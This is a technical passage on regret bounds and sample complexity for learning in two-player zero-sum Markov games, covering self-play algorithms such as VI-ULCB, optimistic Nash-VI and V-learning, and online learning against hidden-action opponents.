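Write $V_1^{\mu,\dagger}=\min_\nu V_1^{\mu,\nu}$ for the reward that $\mu$ guarantees, and $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}=\max_\mu V_1^{\mu,\nu}$ for the most that anyone can earn against $\nu$. The learner's exploitability is $V_1^{\mu,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}$, the amount it would lose if the opponent switched from $\nu$ to a best response. It links regret to the quality of the policy:

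$$\underbrace{V_1^*-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}}_{\text{shortfall of the guarantee}}=\underbrace{V_1^*-V_1^{\mu,\nu}}_{\text{regret in the episode}}+\underbrace{V_1^{\mu,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}}_{\text{exploitability}}.$$

In the example, the regret per visit is $-1/18$ and the exploitability is $1/9$, so the guarantee falls short by $1/18$. A regret bound limits the regret term but not the exploitability.

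The opponent's exploitability is $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\nu}$. Adding the two players' exploitabilities gives the duality gap,

$$V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}=\big(V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^*\big)+\big(V_1^*-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}\big).$$

Both brackets are nonnegative, so if the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, each policy is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax and the pair is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. At $x$, the 5/9 policy and "always 1" have a gap of $1-4/9=5/9$, most of which comes from the opponent's poor play.

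Xie and colleagues mention, as a special case of the online problem, an all-knowing opponent that plays a best response in every episode. Against this opponent, the regret is the total amount by which the learner's guaranteed values fall short of the minimax value, so a bound of order $\sqrt K$ does show that the average policy approaches minimax. A learner cannot count on facing such an opponent, but a self-play algorithm can create one.

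Two learners with low Nash-value regret need not find a minimax policy by playing each other. One player's regret in an episode is $V_1^*-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}$ and the other's is $V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}-V_1^*$, so the two sum to zero. Bounds on both regrets show only that the average reward is close to the value of the game.

External regret would be enough. When the two players' external regrets are added, the reward they actually obtained cancels, which leaves

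$$\max_\mu\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}-\min_\nu\sum_{k=1}^K V_1^{\mu^k,\nu}.$$

The two players' regrets add up to $K$ times the duality gap of two mixtures, in which each player draws one of its $K$ policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. These regrets must be measured against history-dependent policies as well, because a player facing a mixture can learn from the opponent's early moves which policy the opponent drew. Bai and colleagues point out that their hardness result for external regret makes it computationally hard to reach a small duality gap this way.

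### Why self-play needs two tables

The optimistic table gives untried actions high entries, which encourages the learner to try them but discourages the opponent, who wants the reward to be low. If both players used this table at $x$, the opponent would have no reason to try action 2. The opponent needs a second table that errs on the low side.

Bai and Jin therefore maintain an upper and a lower estimate. Each episode they compute, from the last step backwards,

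$$\bar Q_h=\min\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\bar V_{h+1}+\beta,\;H\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta,\;0\},$$

where $\hat P_h\bar V_{h+1}$ is the estimated expected value of the next state. The next step is to choose policies for both players. One might give the learner its maximin policy in the upper table and the opponent its minimax policy in the lower table. Xie and colleagues reject this because it can produce invalid bounds. A game with one state and one step illustrates the problem:

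| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The value is 0.5, which the learner guarantees by playing 2. Suppose the players know every entry except the top right, which they have never tried. That entry is 1 in the upper table and 0 in the lower one.

In the upper table every policy of the learner guarantees 0.5, so an algorithm that breaks the tie badly may choose "always 1". In the lower table the opponent's only minimax policy is also "always 1", because any weight on action 2 would raise the second row above 0.5. The players then choose the top-left cell in every episode and never learn anything new. They earn 0.5, and the upper and lower values both equal the game's true value of 0.5, yet the learner's policy guarantees only 0. The opponent's policy holds the learner to at most 0.5 in every row of the lower table,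 but it is not a best response to the learner's policy.

Bai and Jin's algorithm, VI-ULCB, finds a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game in which the learner's payoffs come from $\bar Q_h$ and the opponent's from $\underline Q_h$. The top-left cell is not an equilibrium of this game, because an opponent facing "always 1" prefers action 2, where its table has 0.

Regret here is the sum of the duality gaps, so it measures each policy against an opponent who exploits it, even though no such opponent takes part. The regret bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK})$. The drawback is that the algorithm must find an equilibrium of a game that is no longer zero-sum, because the two payoff matrices differ. This problem is PPAD-complete, and researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

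### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Xie and colleagues avoid this obstacle by asking for less. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the players draw a pair of actions $(a,b)$ from one joint distribution $\sigma$, and neither would gain by ignoring the draw and committing in advance to a fixed action:

$$\mathbb E_\sigma[\bar Q(a,b)]\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_\sigma[\bar Q(a',b)],\qquad \mathbb E_\sigma[\underline Q(a,b)]\le\min_{b'}\mathbb E_\sigma[\underline Q(a,b')].$$

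Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the two draws are independent. Both CCE conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so a linear program finds a CCE in polynomial time.

In the example above, the top-left cell is not a CCE, because 0.5 exceeds the 0 that the opponent expects from action 2. The top-right and bottom-left cells are both CCEs. Playing the top-right cell reveals the missing entry, and in the bottom-left cell the learner's policy does guarantee 0.5.

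During training the players must coordinate, because their actions may be correlated. Afterwards each player keeps only its own marginal distribution, $\mu$ or $\nu$. The CCE conditions are strong enough to make the estimates enclose what these separate policies can guarantee. Suppose that the upper estimate at step $h+1$ is at least the best-response value $V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}$, and that the bonus covers the estimation error. Then

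$$\begin{aligned}
\bar V_h(s)&=\mathbb E_\sigma[\bar Q_h(s,a,b)]\\
&\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}[\bar Q_h(s,a',b)]\\
&\ge\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}[Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s,a',b)]=V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of $V_{h+1}^{\dagger,\nu}$ at the next state. The first inequality is the learner's CCE condition. The symmetric argument for the lower table gives

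$$\underline V_h\le V_h^{\mu,\dagger}\le V_h^*\le V_h^{\dagger,\nu}\le\bar V_h.$$

The duality gap is therefore at most $\bar V_1-\underline V_1$. The players draw their actions from $\sigma$, so we can expand this difference step by step along the path they follow, much as we expand the gap in the online proof. Each step adds at most a small multiple of the bonus, and the total over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt K$.

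Unlike the values of zero-sum matrix games, the CCE values of two almost identical pairs of tables can differ by about 1. With linear features, this breaks the usual proof of a bound that holds for all value functions at once. Xie and colleagues therefore round the tables to a finite grid before solving for a CCE. They show that a CCE of the rounded game is almost a CCE of the original, and they prove a summed gap of $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$ for $d$ features.

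### From a summed gap to one good policy

Suppose that every episode starts in the same state and that the differences $\bar V_1^k-\underline V_1^k$ add up to at most $C\sqrt K$. The smallest of them is no larger than their average, which is at most $C/\sqrt K$. The algorithm computed all these differences itself, so it can find the episode with the smallest one and output the marginal policies from that episode. The duality gap of that pair is at most $\varepsilon$ once

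$$K\ge\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $C=50$, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 takes 250,000 episodes, and reaching 0.05 takes a million. For VI-ULCB, $C^2$ is $H^4S^2AB$ up to logarithmic factors.

An online learner could also compute a lower table to check its own policy. In the 5/9 example, suppose both players have also chosen 2 together 25 times. The second column of the lower table is then 0 and 0.8, so the learner can guarantee only $\tfrac49\times0.8\approx0.356$, while its upper estimate is 0.556. It can compute this gap of 0.2 but cannot close it, because it can collect the missing data only when the opponent chooses the relevant action.

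Jin, Liu and Yu collect such data more directly. In the self-play version of GOLF_with_Exploiter, the learner plays its optimistic maximin policy, as in the online setting, and the exploiter computes an approximate best response to it from past data. The same computation gives a lower estimate of the value the learner's policy guarantees. Training can stop when this estimate is close to the learner's optimistic upper estimate. For $d$ linear features, and with rewards that total at most 1 per episode, this takes about $H^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

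### How many episodes self-play needs

The table below omits constants and logarithms. Its third column compares each count with the lower bound of order $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ for $H=10$, $S=100$ and $A=B=10$.

| Algorithm | Episodes for accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Multiple of the lower bound | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-VI | $H^4S^3A^3B^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 billion | One Markov pair |
| VI-ULCB | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | 5,000 | One Markov pair |
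| Nash Q-learning | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 500 | Nested mixture |
| Nash V-learning | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 | Nested mixture |
| Optimistic Nash-VI | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 | One Markov pair |

Bai and colleagues' self-play version of Nash Q-learning updates one entry of each table per step and then computes a CCE at the current state. Its upper and lower estimates enclose the minimax value, and their average difference is about $\sqrt{H^5SAB/K}$. These bounds are enough to learn the value of the game, but as Bai and colleagues stress, they do not show that the policies used during learning are good.

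Each entry in the Q-table averages targets from many earlier visits, when the players were using other policies at the later steps. None of those policies matches the entry on its own, so Bai and colleagues construct a "certified policy" that does. It starts with the policy from a randomly chosen episode. After each step, it picks one of the earlier visits to the same state and pair of actions at random, using the same weights as the average, and continues with the policy from that visit's episode. The certified policy depends on the history of play, and running it requires storing the policies from all $K$ episodes.

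Nash V-learning keeps values for states instead of pairs of actions, and each player runs a bandit algorithm at every state, so the number of samples it needs grows with $A+B$ instead of $AB$. *V-Learning* (2021) extends the approach to games with many players, where the number of samples grows with the size of the largest action set instead of the product of all the sizes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues came closest to the lower bound with optimistic Nash-VI, which recomputes both tables before each episode. The factor $\sqrt S$ in the bonus is harder to remove here than for the fixed function $V^*$, because self-play must enclose best-response values, which depend on the data through the current policies. They handle this by adding a second bonus, $\tfrac cH\hat P_h(\bar V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1})$, where $c$ is a constant. It covers the error from the data-dependent part, up to a term that shrinks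 like $1/n$. It also enlarges the gap by a factor of about $1+c/H$ per step, or at most $e^c$ over the episode. In self-play the gap shrinks as data accumulates, so this bonus shrinks too. A variance-based bonus removes a further factor of $H$. The remaining distance to the lower bound is a factor of $AB/(A+B)$, which is less than $\min\{A,B\}$.

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) later reached the same leading count with less memory. Its algorithm stores only about $HSAB$ numbers and, unlike Nash-VI, keeps no transition counts, but it still outputs one Markov pair. However, its bound applies only after about $SABH^{10}$ steps, compared with $S^3ABH^4$ for Nash-VI. For the sizes in the table, these are $10^{14}$ and $10^{12}$ steps. The newer bound applies sooner only if $S$ exceeds $H^3$.

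Some tasks require a number of episodes that grows with the product $AB$. One is reward-free exploration, where the players explore without seeing rewards and must then be able to solve the game for any rewards they are given. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that this takes at least on the order of $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With a simulator that returns a sample for any state and pair of actions on request, the Q-FTRL algorithm achieves the optimal sample count for two-player zero-sum games (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This count grows with $A+B$, but the simulator removes the need to explore.

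## V-learning when the opponent's actions are hidden

Optimistic minimax value iteration counts observed transitions for each state and pair of actions. A learner who cannot see the opponent's action $b$ can only count them for each state and its own action $a$. The resulting frequencies estimate $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$ averaged over the opponent's actions, and that average changes when the opponent changes policy. If the opponent in the matching game plays 1 for 5,000 episodes and then 2 for 5,000, the learner's action 1 at $s_1$ leads to $x$ every time in the first half and never in the second. The overall frequency of 1/2 is wrong for both halves, and collecting more data does not correct the error.

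A learner who keeps a table over its own actions and always takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate is also predictable, so an opponent who knows the algorithm can mismatch it at $x$ in every episode. The learner therefore needs a randomised policy that performs well even when the payoffs of its actions change arbitrarily.

V-learning runs one adversarial bandit algorithm for each state and step. Such an algorithm repeatedly chooses among $A$ actions and sees only the loss of the action it chose, while an adversary sets the losses, so it suits a changing opponent whose actions are hidden. Bai and colleagues introduced V-learning for self-play, and Tian and colleagues adapted it to an uncontrolled opponent as V-OL. With V-OL they proved the first regret bound for hidden actions that grows more slowly than $K$.

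### The algorithm, line by line

For each step $h$ and state $s$, the learner stores a visit count, a running value $W_h(s)$ that starts at $H$, and a running loss $L_h(s,a)$ for each of its own actions, starting at 0. Its policy $\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)$ starts uniform. The value it passes to earlier steps is $V_h(s)=\min\{W_h(s),\,H-h+1\}$, with $V_{H+1}=0$. When play reaches $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, the learner does the following.

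1. It draws an action $a$ from $\mu_h(\cdot\mid s)$ and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.

2. It updates the running value, with a bonus $\beta_t$:

$$W_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,W_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big).$$

3. It estimates a loss for every action. The action it played gets

$$\ell(a)=\frac{H-r-V_{h+1}(s')}{\mu_h(a\mid s)+\eta_t},$$

   and all the others get 0.

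4. It updates the running losses, $L_h(s,a')\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)L_h(s,a')+\alpha_t\,\ell(a')$ for every action $a'$.

5. It sets the new policy at $s$ by exponential weights, $\mu_h(a'\mid s)\propto\exp\{-\eta_t L_h(s,a')/\alpha_t\}$.

The cap in $V_h$ keeps the numerator in line 3 between 0 and $H$, which the bandit guarantee requires. Tian and colleagues' own listing omits the cap, but Bai and colleagues' self-play algorithm caps the value at $H$.

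None of these lines uses the opponent's action. The learner uses the value $V_h(s)$ only at the previous step, to judge the actions that led to $s$, and not to choose an action at $s$.

Dividing by the probability in line 3 corrects for how rarely the learner sees each action's loss. Suppose it plays action 2 with probability 0.2 and the loss is 1. Without $\eta_t$, the estimate would be 5 when it plays action 2 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. With $\eta_t=0.1$, the estimate when it plays action 2 is about 3.3, and the average is 0.67. The bias makes the estimates more stable, because none can exceed $H/\eta_t$ however unlikely the action was. *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) calls this implicit exploration and shows that it gives bounds that hold with high probability. Earlier algorithms got such bounds by making the learner play uniformly at random for at least on the order of $\sqrt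 n$ of $n$ rounds, which wastes rounds when many actions are bad.

Exponential weights are one choice among several. *V-Learning* states the method with an arbitrary adversarial bandit algorithm in this role.

### How quickly the learner forgets

The parameters are

$$\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},\qquad \beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A\,\iota}{t}},\qquad \eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{GH\log A}{At}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\iota=\log(HSAK/\delta)$ and $\delta$ is the failure probability. The number $G\ge1$ controls how strongly the learner favours recent visits. With $G=1$ the learning rate is the one that *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) introduced for single-agent problems, and that Nash Q-learning also uses.

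After $t$ visits, the running value is a weighted average of all earlier targets. The weight on the $i$-th visit is $\alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^t(1-\alpha_j)$, and the weights add up to 1. The first $n$ visits have a total weight of about $(n/t)^{GH+1}$. For example, if $H=10$ and a state has 10,000 visits, the last 100 carry about 10% of the weight when $G=1$ and about 64% when $G=10$.

The proof uses two properties of these weights. First, their squares add up to at most $2GH/t$, so the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of $t/(2GH)$ observations. Second, the total weight a single visit receives over all later times is $1+1/(GH)$. With a plain average, where $\alpha_t=1/t$, this total would grow like $\log K$, and the excess would compound over the $H$ steps.

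### The bandit guarantee makes the values optimistic

Write $[r_h+P_hV](s,a,b)$ for the immediate reward plus the expected value of $V$ at the next state. Suppose play reached $s$ at step $h$ in episodes $k_1,\dots,k_t$, and let $V^{k}$ be the values at the start of episode $k$. The central lemma compares the targets the learner received with what the best fixed distribution over its actions would have earned on the same visits. With high probability, for every state, step and $t$,

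$$\max_\mu\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu,\,b\sim\nu_h^{k_i}}\big[r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^{k_i}\big](s,a,b)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\big(r^{k_i}+V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s_{h+1}^{k_i})\big)\;\le\;c\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A\,\iota}{t}}.$$

The size of the right-hand side follows from the effective number of observations, $n=t/(GH)$. Random draws of actions and next states shift an average of $n$ targets of size up to $H$ by about $H/\sqrt n$. A bandit algorithm with $A$ actions falls short of the best fixed choice by about $H\sqrt{A/n}$ per round. The bandit term is larger and equals $\sqrt{GH^3A/t}$.

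Optimism follows by backward induction. Suppose $V_{h+1}^k\ge V_{h+1}^*$ in every episode, and let $\mu^*$ be the learner's minimax distribution at $s$. It secures $V_h^*(s)$ against every distribution of the opponent's actions, including each one the opponent used, so

$$\begin{aligned}
V_h^*(s)&\le\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu^*,\,b\sim\nu_h^{k_i}}\big[r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^*\big](s,a,b)\\
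&\le\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu^*,\,b\sim\nu_h^{k_i}}\big[r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^{k_i}\big](s,a,b)\\
&\le\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\big(r^{k_i}+V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s_{h+1}^{k_i})+\beta_i\big)=W_h(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the induction hypothesis. The third uses the lemma, because the weighted average of the bonuses is at least $\beta_t$. Since $V_h^*(s)$ is also at most the cap, $V_h(s)\ge V_h^*(s)$.

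Value iteration gets an upper estimate of the minimax value by raising every entry of a table over action pairs. V-OL gets one without tracking which pair produced each target. A learner with low bandit regret has collected at least about as much as $\mu^*$ would have on the same visits, so adding the bonus to what it collected gives such an estimate.

### Why the opponent's action count drops out

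On each visit to a state, the opponent affects the bandit algorithm only through a list of $A$ losses, one for each of the learner's actions. The guarantee holds for every list of numbers between 0 and $H$, even if the opponent chooses it after seeing $\mu^k$, so it does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. The proof also sums failure probabilities only over states, steps and visit counts.

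With $H=10$, $S=100$, and five players who each have $A=10$ actions, a table over all the players' actions has 100 million entries. V-OL's table of running losses has 10,000, regardless of the number of players. The learner doesn't need to know how many other players there are, and it doesn't solve any matrix games because line 5 is an explicit formula.

### From optimism to a regret bound

By optimism, the regret is at most the sum over episodes of the gap at the first step, where

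$$\Delta_h^k=V_h^k(s_h^k)-V_h^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_h^k).$$

Let $f_h^k$ be the expected target in episode $k$, that is, the expectation of $[r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^k]$ at $s_h^k$ when both players use their actual policies. After at least one visit, the running value is a weighted average of past expected targets plus noise and bonuses:

$$V_h^k(s_h^k)\le\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i f_h^{k_i}+c'\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A\,\iota}{t}}.$$

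Now sum over all episodes. Each $f_h^{k}$ reappears in the averages at later visits to the same state, with a total weight of at most $1+1/(GH)$, so

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i}\alpha_t^if_h^{k_i}\le\Big(1+\frac1{GH}\Big)\sum_{k=1}^Kf_h^k.$$

Subtract what the learner really expects to earn from step $h$ on, $u_h^k=V_h^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_h^k)$. The difference $f_h^k-u_h^k$ is the expected gap at the next state, which equals $\Delta_{h+1}^k$ up to an error with mean zero. Therefore

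$$\sum_k\Delta_h^k\;\lesssim\;\Big(1+\frac1{GH}\Big)\sum_k\Delta_{h+1}^k\;+\;\frac1{GH}\sum_ku_h^k\;+\;\sum_k\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A\,\iota}{t}}.$$

The middle term is the unusual one. Since $u_h^k\le H$, it is at most $K/G$ at each step, and over $H$ steps it comes to $KH/G$. The last term adds up to about $\sqrt{GH^3SAK\iota}$ per step, because $K$ visits spread over $S$ states give a sum of $1/\sqrt t$ of at most $2\sqrt{SK}$. Applying the inequality $H$ times multiplies everything by at most $(1+1/(GH))^H\le e$, provided $G\ge1$. With $H^2S$ for first visits, the result is

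$$\mathrm{NR}_K\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{GH^5SAK\,\iota}+\frac{KH}{G}+H^2S.$$

The two terms with $G$ pull in opposite directions. A larger $G$ makes the learner forget faster, which shrinks $KH/G$ but leaves it with fewer effective observations and more noise. They are equal at

$$G=\frac1H\Big(\frac K{SA}\Big)^{1/3},$$

and both are then $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. For $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=10$ and a billion episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, the terms are as follows.

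| $G$ | Noise, $\sqrt{GH^5SAK}$ | Lag, $KH/G$ | Sum per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2\times10^8$ | $10^{10}$ | 10.3 |
| 10 | $10^9$ | $10^9$ | 2.0 |
| 100 | $3.2\times10^9$ | $10^8$ | 3.3 |

An episode's total reward is at most 10, so the first row gives no information.

The best $G$ is at least 1 only if $K\ge H^3SA$, and the theorem has a separate case for smaller $K$. That case adds little, since its bound exceeds $HK$, the largest possible regret. Tian and colleagues' 2021 published version has an extra term of order $GH^3S$, which never dominates once $K\ge H^3SA$.

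Choosing $G$ requires knowing $K$ in advance. The standard fix is to restart the algorithm in phases of $1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$ episodes, tuning $G$ to each phase. The phases' bounds grow geometrically, so they sum to less than three times the bound for a known $K$.

A learner that can see the opponent's actions may still ignore them and run V-OL, whose $K^{2/3}$ bound can be smaller than that of value iteration for many episodes. With the same sizes and $B=10$, V-OL's bound falls below $HK$ after about $10^6$ episodes, while the value iteration bound $H^2S\sqrt{ABK}$ does so after about $10^8$. The two bounds are equal at $K=S^4AB^3$, which is $10^{12}$ episodes. If the opponent is four players with ten actions each, then $B=10{,}000$ and the bounds are equal at $10^{21}$ episodes.

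### Why $G=1$ fails online

Self-play uses $G=1$, which makes the term $KH/G$ the trivial bound $KH$. A small game shows that this isn't merely a loose estimate. At the first step the learner can stay, which earns 0.5 and ends the episode, or try to enter a room. If it tries to enter, the opponent lets it in or turns it away with a reward of 0. In the room, only the opponent acts, setting the learner's reward to 0 or 1. The opponent can always hold a learner that tries to enter to a reward of 0, so the minimax value is 0.5.

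For $n$ episodes, the opponent lets the learner in with probability 0.52 and gives a reward of 1 in the room. Entering earns the learner 0.52 on average, so it learns to enter almost every time and gains $0.02n$ over the minimax value. After these episodes, it has visited the room about $0.52n$ times and estimates the room's value at about 1. The opponent then lets the learner in every time and gives a reward of 0. With $H=2$ and $G=1$, the old visits keep a weight of $(0.52n/t)^3$ after $t$ total visits. The estimate therefore stays above 0.5 until $t$ has grown by 26%, which takes $0.135n$ episodes. During that time the learner still estimates that entering is better than staying, so it loses 0.5 per episode, or $0.068n$ in total.

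For large $n$, where the bonuses are negligible, the regret at that point is about $0.048n$, or 4% of the number of episodes played. With $G=10$, the exponent is 21 instead of 3, so the room's value falls to 0.5 after only 3.4% more visits, and the regret drops to $0.009n$.

### The symmetry that self-play had

In self-play, the same excess factor $1+1/H$ does no harm. Bai and colleagues run a second copy of the algorithm for the other player, which produces a lower value $\underline V_h$ alongside the upper value $\overline V_h$. Both copies update at the same visits, with the same weights and the same observed rewards. When one subtracts the lower value from the upper one, the rewards cancel:

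$$\big(\overline V_h^k-\underline V_h^k\big)(s)=\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\big(\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}-\underline V_{h+1}^{k_i}\big)(s_{h+1}^{k_i})+\text{bonuses}.$$

(The equation omits the caps and holds after the first visit.) The factor $1+1/H$ then multiplies only a shrinking gap, and the $KH/G$ term does not appear.

An online learner compares an average over past episodes with its expected reward in the current episode, under the current pair of policies. No terms cancel, so the excess weight of $1/(GH)$ multiplies the whole reward. The learner could also compute a lower table, but that table is guaranteed to lie below $V^*$ only when the other player runs its own bandit algorithm, which keeps the rewards down. An opponent who plays badly would push the lower table above $V^*$.

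Tian and colleagues note that a fixed opponent restores the symmetry, since it can be treated as a player with a single action who also runs V-OL. They still did not obtain a $\sqrt K$ rate in this case, because the two tables then bound the best achievable value from above and below, not the value of the policies the learner plays. Liu and colleagues settled the fixed-opponent case in February 2026 with an epoch-based version of V-learning.

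Tian and colleagues' parameters with $G=1$ also improve self-play. If both players use them, Nash V-learning needs on the order of $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes instead of $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$. Online play needs less memory than self-play, though, because V-OL never has to output a policy that is safe against a best response and can discard its old policies.

### A gap that need not close

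Proofs for optimistic algorithms in single-agent problems usually rely on the value estimates approaching the optimal values, but Tian and colleagues point out that V-OL's estimates need not approach $V^*$. Suppose that at some state $s$, the learner's minimax distribution earns at least $C$ more against every policy the opponent uses than it would against the opponent's minimax policy. By the bandit lemma, $V_h^k(s)$ then stays at least $C$ above $V_h^*(s)$, however many episodes the learner plays.

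This partly explains the rate. Subtracting the fixed number $V_h^*(s)$ from both the past targets and the current reward would not remove the term $KH/G$ against a weak opponent, because the excess weight would then multiply the difference between the targets and $V_h^*(s)$, which stays large. In the game with the room, the opponent exploits this by giving high rewards in the room for long enough to raise the learner's estimate and then stopping.

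The learner benefits if the opponent stays weak. The proof bounds the sum of the first-step gaps $\Delta_1^k$ between the learner's reward and its own optimistic value. When that value is well above $V^*$, this bound is stronger than one on regret against $V^*$. If the opponent in the matching game always plays 1, for example, the best fixed distribution against it earns 1 at $x$, so $V_2^k(x)$ stays at 1 by the bandit lemma. The same argument at $s_1$ gives $V_1^k(s_1)\ge1$. The learner's total reward is then at least $K$ minus a term of order $K^{2/3}$. Since the minimax benchmark is $K/4$, the learner's Nash-value regret is about $-3K/4$ for large $K$.

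The optimism argument uses only the distributions the opponent played, rather than all the policies available to the opponent, so it still holds with the empirical value $V^{\mathrm{emp}}$ in place of $V^*$. V-OL's bound of order $K^{2/3}$ therefore also applies to empirical Nash-value regret, and hence to external regret against a fixed Markov opponent.

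## Bounds that improve when the opponent changes little

V-OL's regret bound is of order $K^{2/3}$ even if the opponent never changes policy. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues gave a method whose regret bound is of order $\sqrt K$ against a fixed opponent and rises towards $K^{2/3}$ as the opponent changes more. Their upper bounds are on empirical Nash-value regret, in which the benchmark's opponent is limited to distributions that the real opponent played. This regret is at least as large as Nash-value regret, so the bounds hold for both.

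### V-learning in epochs

V-OL forgets old visits gradually, by giving them less and less weight. Epoch V-learning instead discards them in batches. For each state $s$ and step $h$, it divides the visits into epochs of lengths $n_1,n_2,\dots$, where

$$n_0=1,\qquad n_j=\lceil(1+\eta)\,n_{j-1}\rceil .$$

The growth factor $\eta$ is a parameter between 0 and $1/H$. In each epoch, the learner does the following at $s$.

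1. It starts a new adversarial bandit algorithm, which begins with a uniform policy and knows nothing about earlier epochs.
2. On every visit it draws an action from this bandit algorithm and gives it the target $r+V_{h+1}(s')$ as feedback. The value $V_h(s)$ that it passes to earlier steps stays the same throughout the epoch.
3. After $n_j$ visits it replaces $V_h(s)$ with

$$U_j=\min\{H-h+1,\ \text{average target in epoch } j+\beta_{n_j}\},\qquad \beta_n=\sqrt{\iota/n},$$

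where $\iota$ is $H^2A$ up to logarithms. In the first epoch the value is $U_0=H-h+1$.

When an epoch ends, the new value depends on about $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of all visits so far, or one in eleven for $\eta=0.1$. A smaller $\eta$ therefore discards old visits faster. This $\eta$ corresponds to $1/(GH)$ in V-OL.

Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this scheme for self-play, with $\eta$ fixed at $1/H$, to get a simpler algorithm. Earlier versions of V-learning weight visits unequally, so they need a bandit algorithm with a guarantee for weighted sums. Here all visits within an epoch count equally, so a standard bandit algorithm and its existing analysis are enough. Liu and colleagues kept the scheme but made $\eta$ adjustable, and their proof has to work without control of the opponent.

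### How far the opponent strays from one policy

The bound depends on a quantity $C$ that measures how much the opponent's behaviour varies. For each state $s$, consider the game that defines the empirical value, and let $\nu_h^*(\cdot\mid s)$ be the opponent's minimax choice there among all mixtures of the distributions it played at $s$. Then

$$C=\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{k=1}^K \mathrm{TV}\big(\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s_h^k),\,\nu_h^*(\cdot\mid s_h^k)\big).$$

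The total variation distance TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The sum covers only the states that the learner visits. $C$ is at most $HK$, and it is zero if the opponent never changes policy.

Suppose the opponent in the matching game plays action 1 at $x$ with a probability that varies between 0.9 and 1. Its minimax choice from this range is 0.9, which makes its action hardest to predict, so each visit to $x$ adds at most 0.1 to $C$.

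For an opponent that does not react to the learner's past actions, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\mathrm{ENR}_K\;\lesssim\;\eta H^3C+H\sqrt{\frac{\iota SK}{\eta}}\qquad\text{if } \frac SK\le\eta\le\frac1H .$$

Here $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithms. Apart from factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$, the bound is $\eta C+\sqrt{K/\eta}$.

### Where $C$ enters the proof

By the same optimism argument as for V-OL, $V_h^k(s)\ge V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$, so the regret is at most the sum of the gaps between the learner's optimistic values and its policies' expected returns. The gap at step $h$ equals the expected gap at the next state plus the difference between $V_h^k(s_h^k)$ and the expected target in that episode. Bounding the regret therefore reduces to summing these differences over steps and episodes.

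Fix a state. During epoch $j$ the learner uses the old value $U_{j-1}$, while the targets it collects average at least $U_j-\beta_{n_j}$. Up to random noise, which is no larger than the bonuses, the differences in this epoch therefore add up to at most

$$n_j\,(U_{j-1}-U_j)+n_j\beta_{n_j}.$$

The bonus terms give the $\sqrt{K/\eta}$ part of the bound. Each term equals $\sqrt{\iota n_j}$, and each state has at most about $(1+\eta)\log K/\eta$ epochs, which is 152 for $\eta=0.1$ and $K=10^6$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonus terms for all states at one step sum to at most about $\sqrt{\iota SK\log K/\eta}$.

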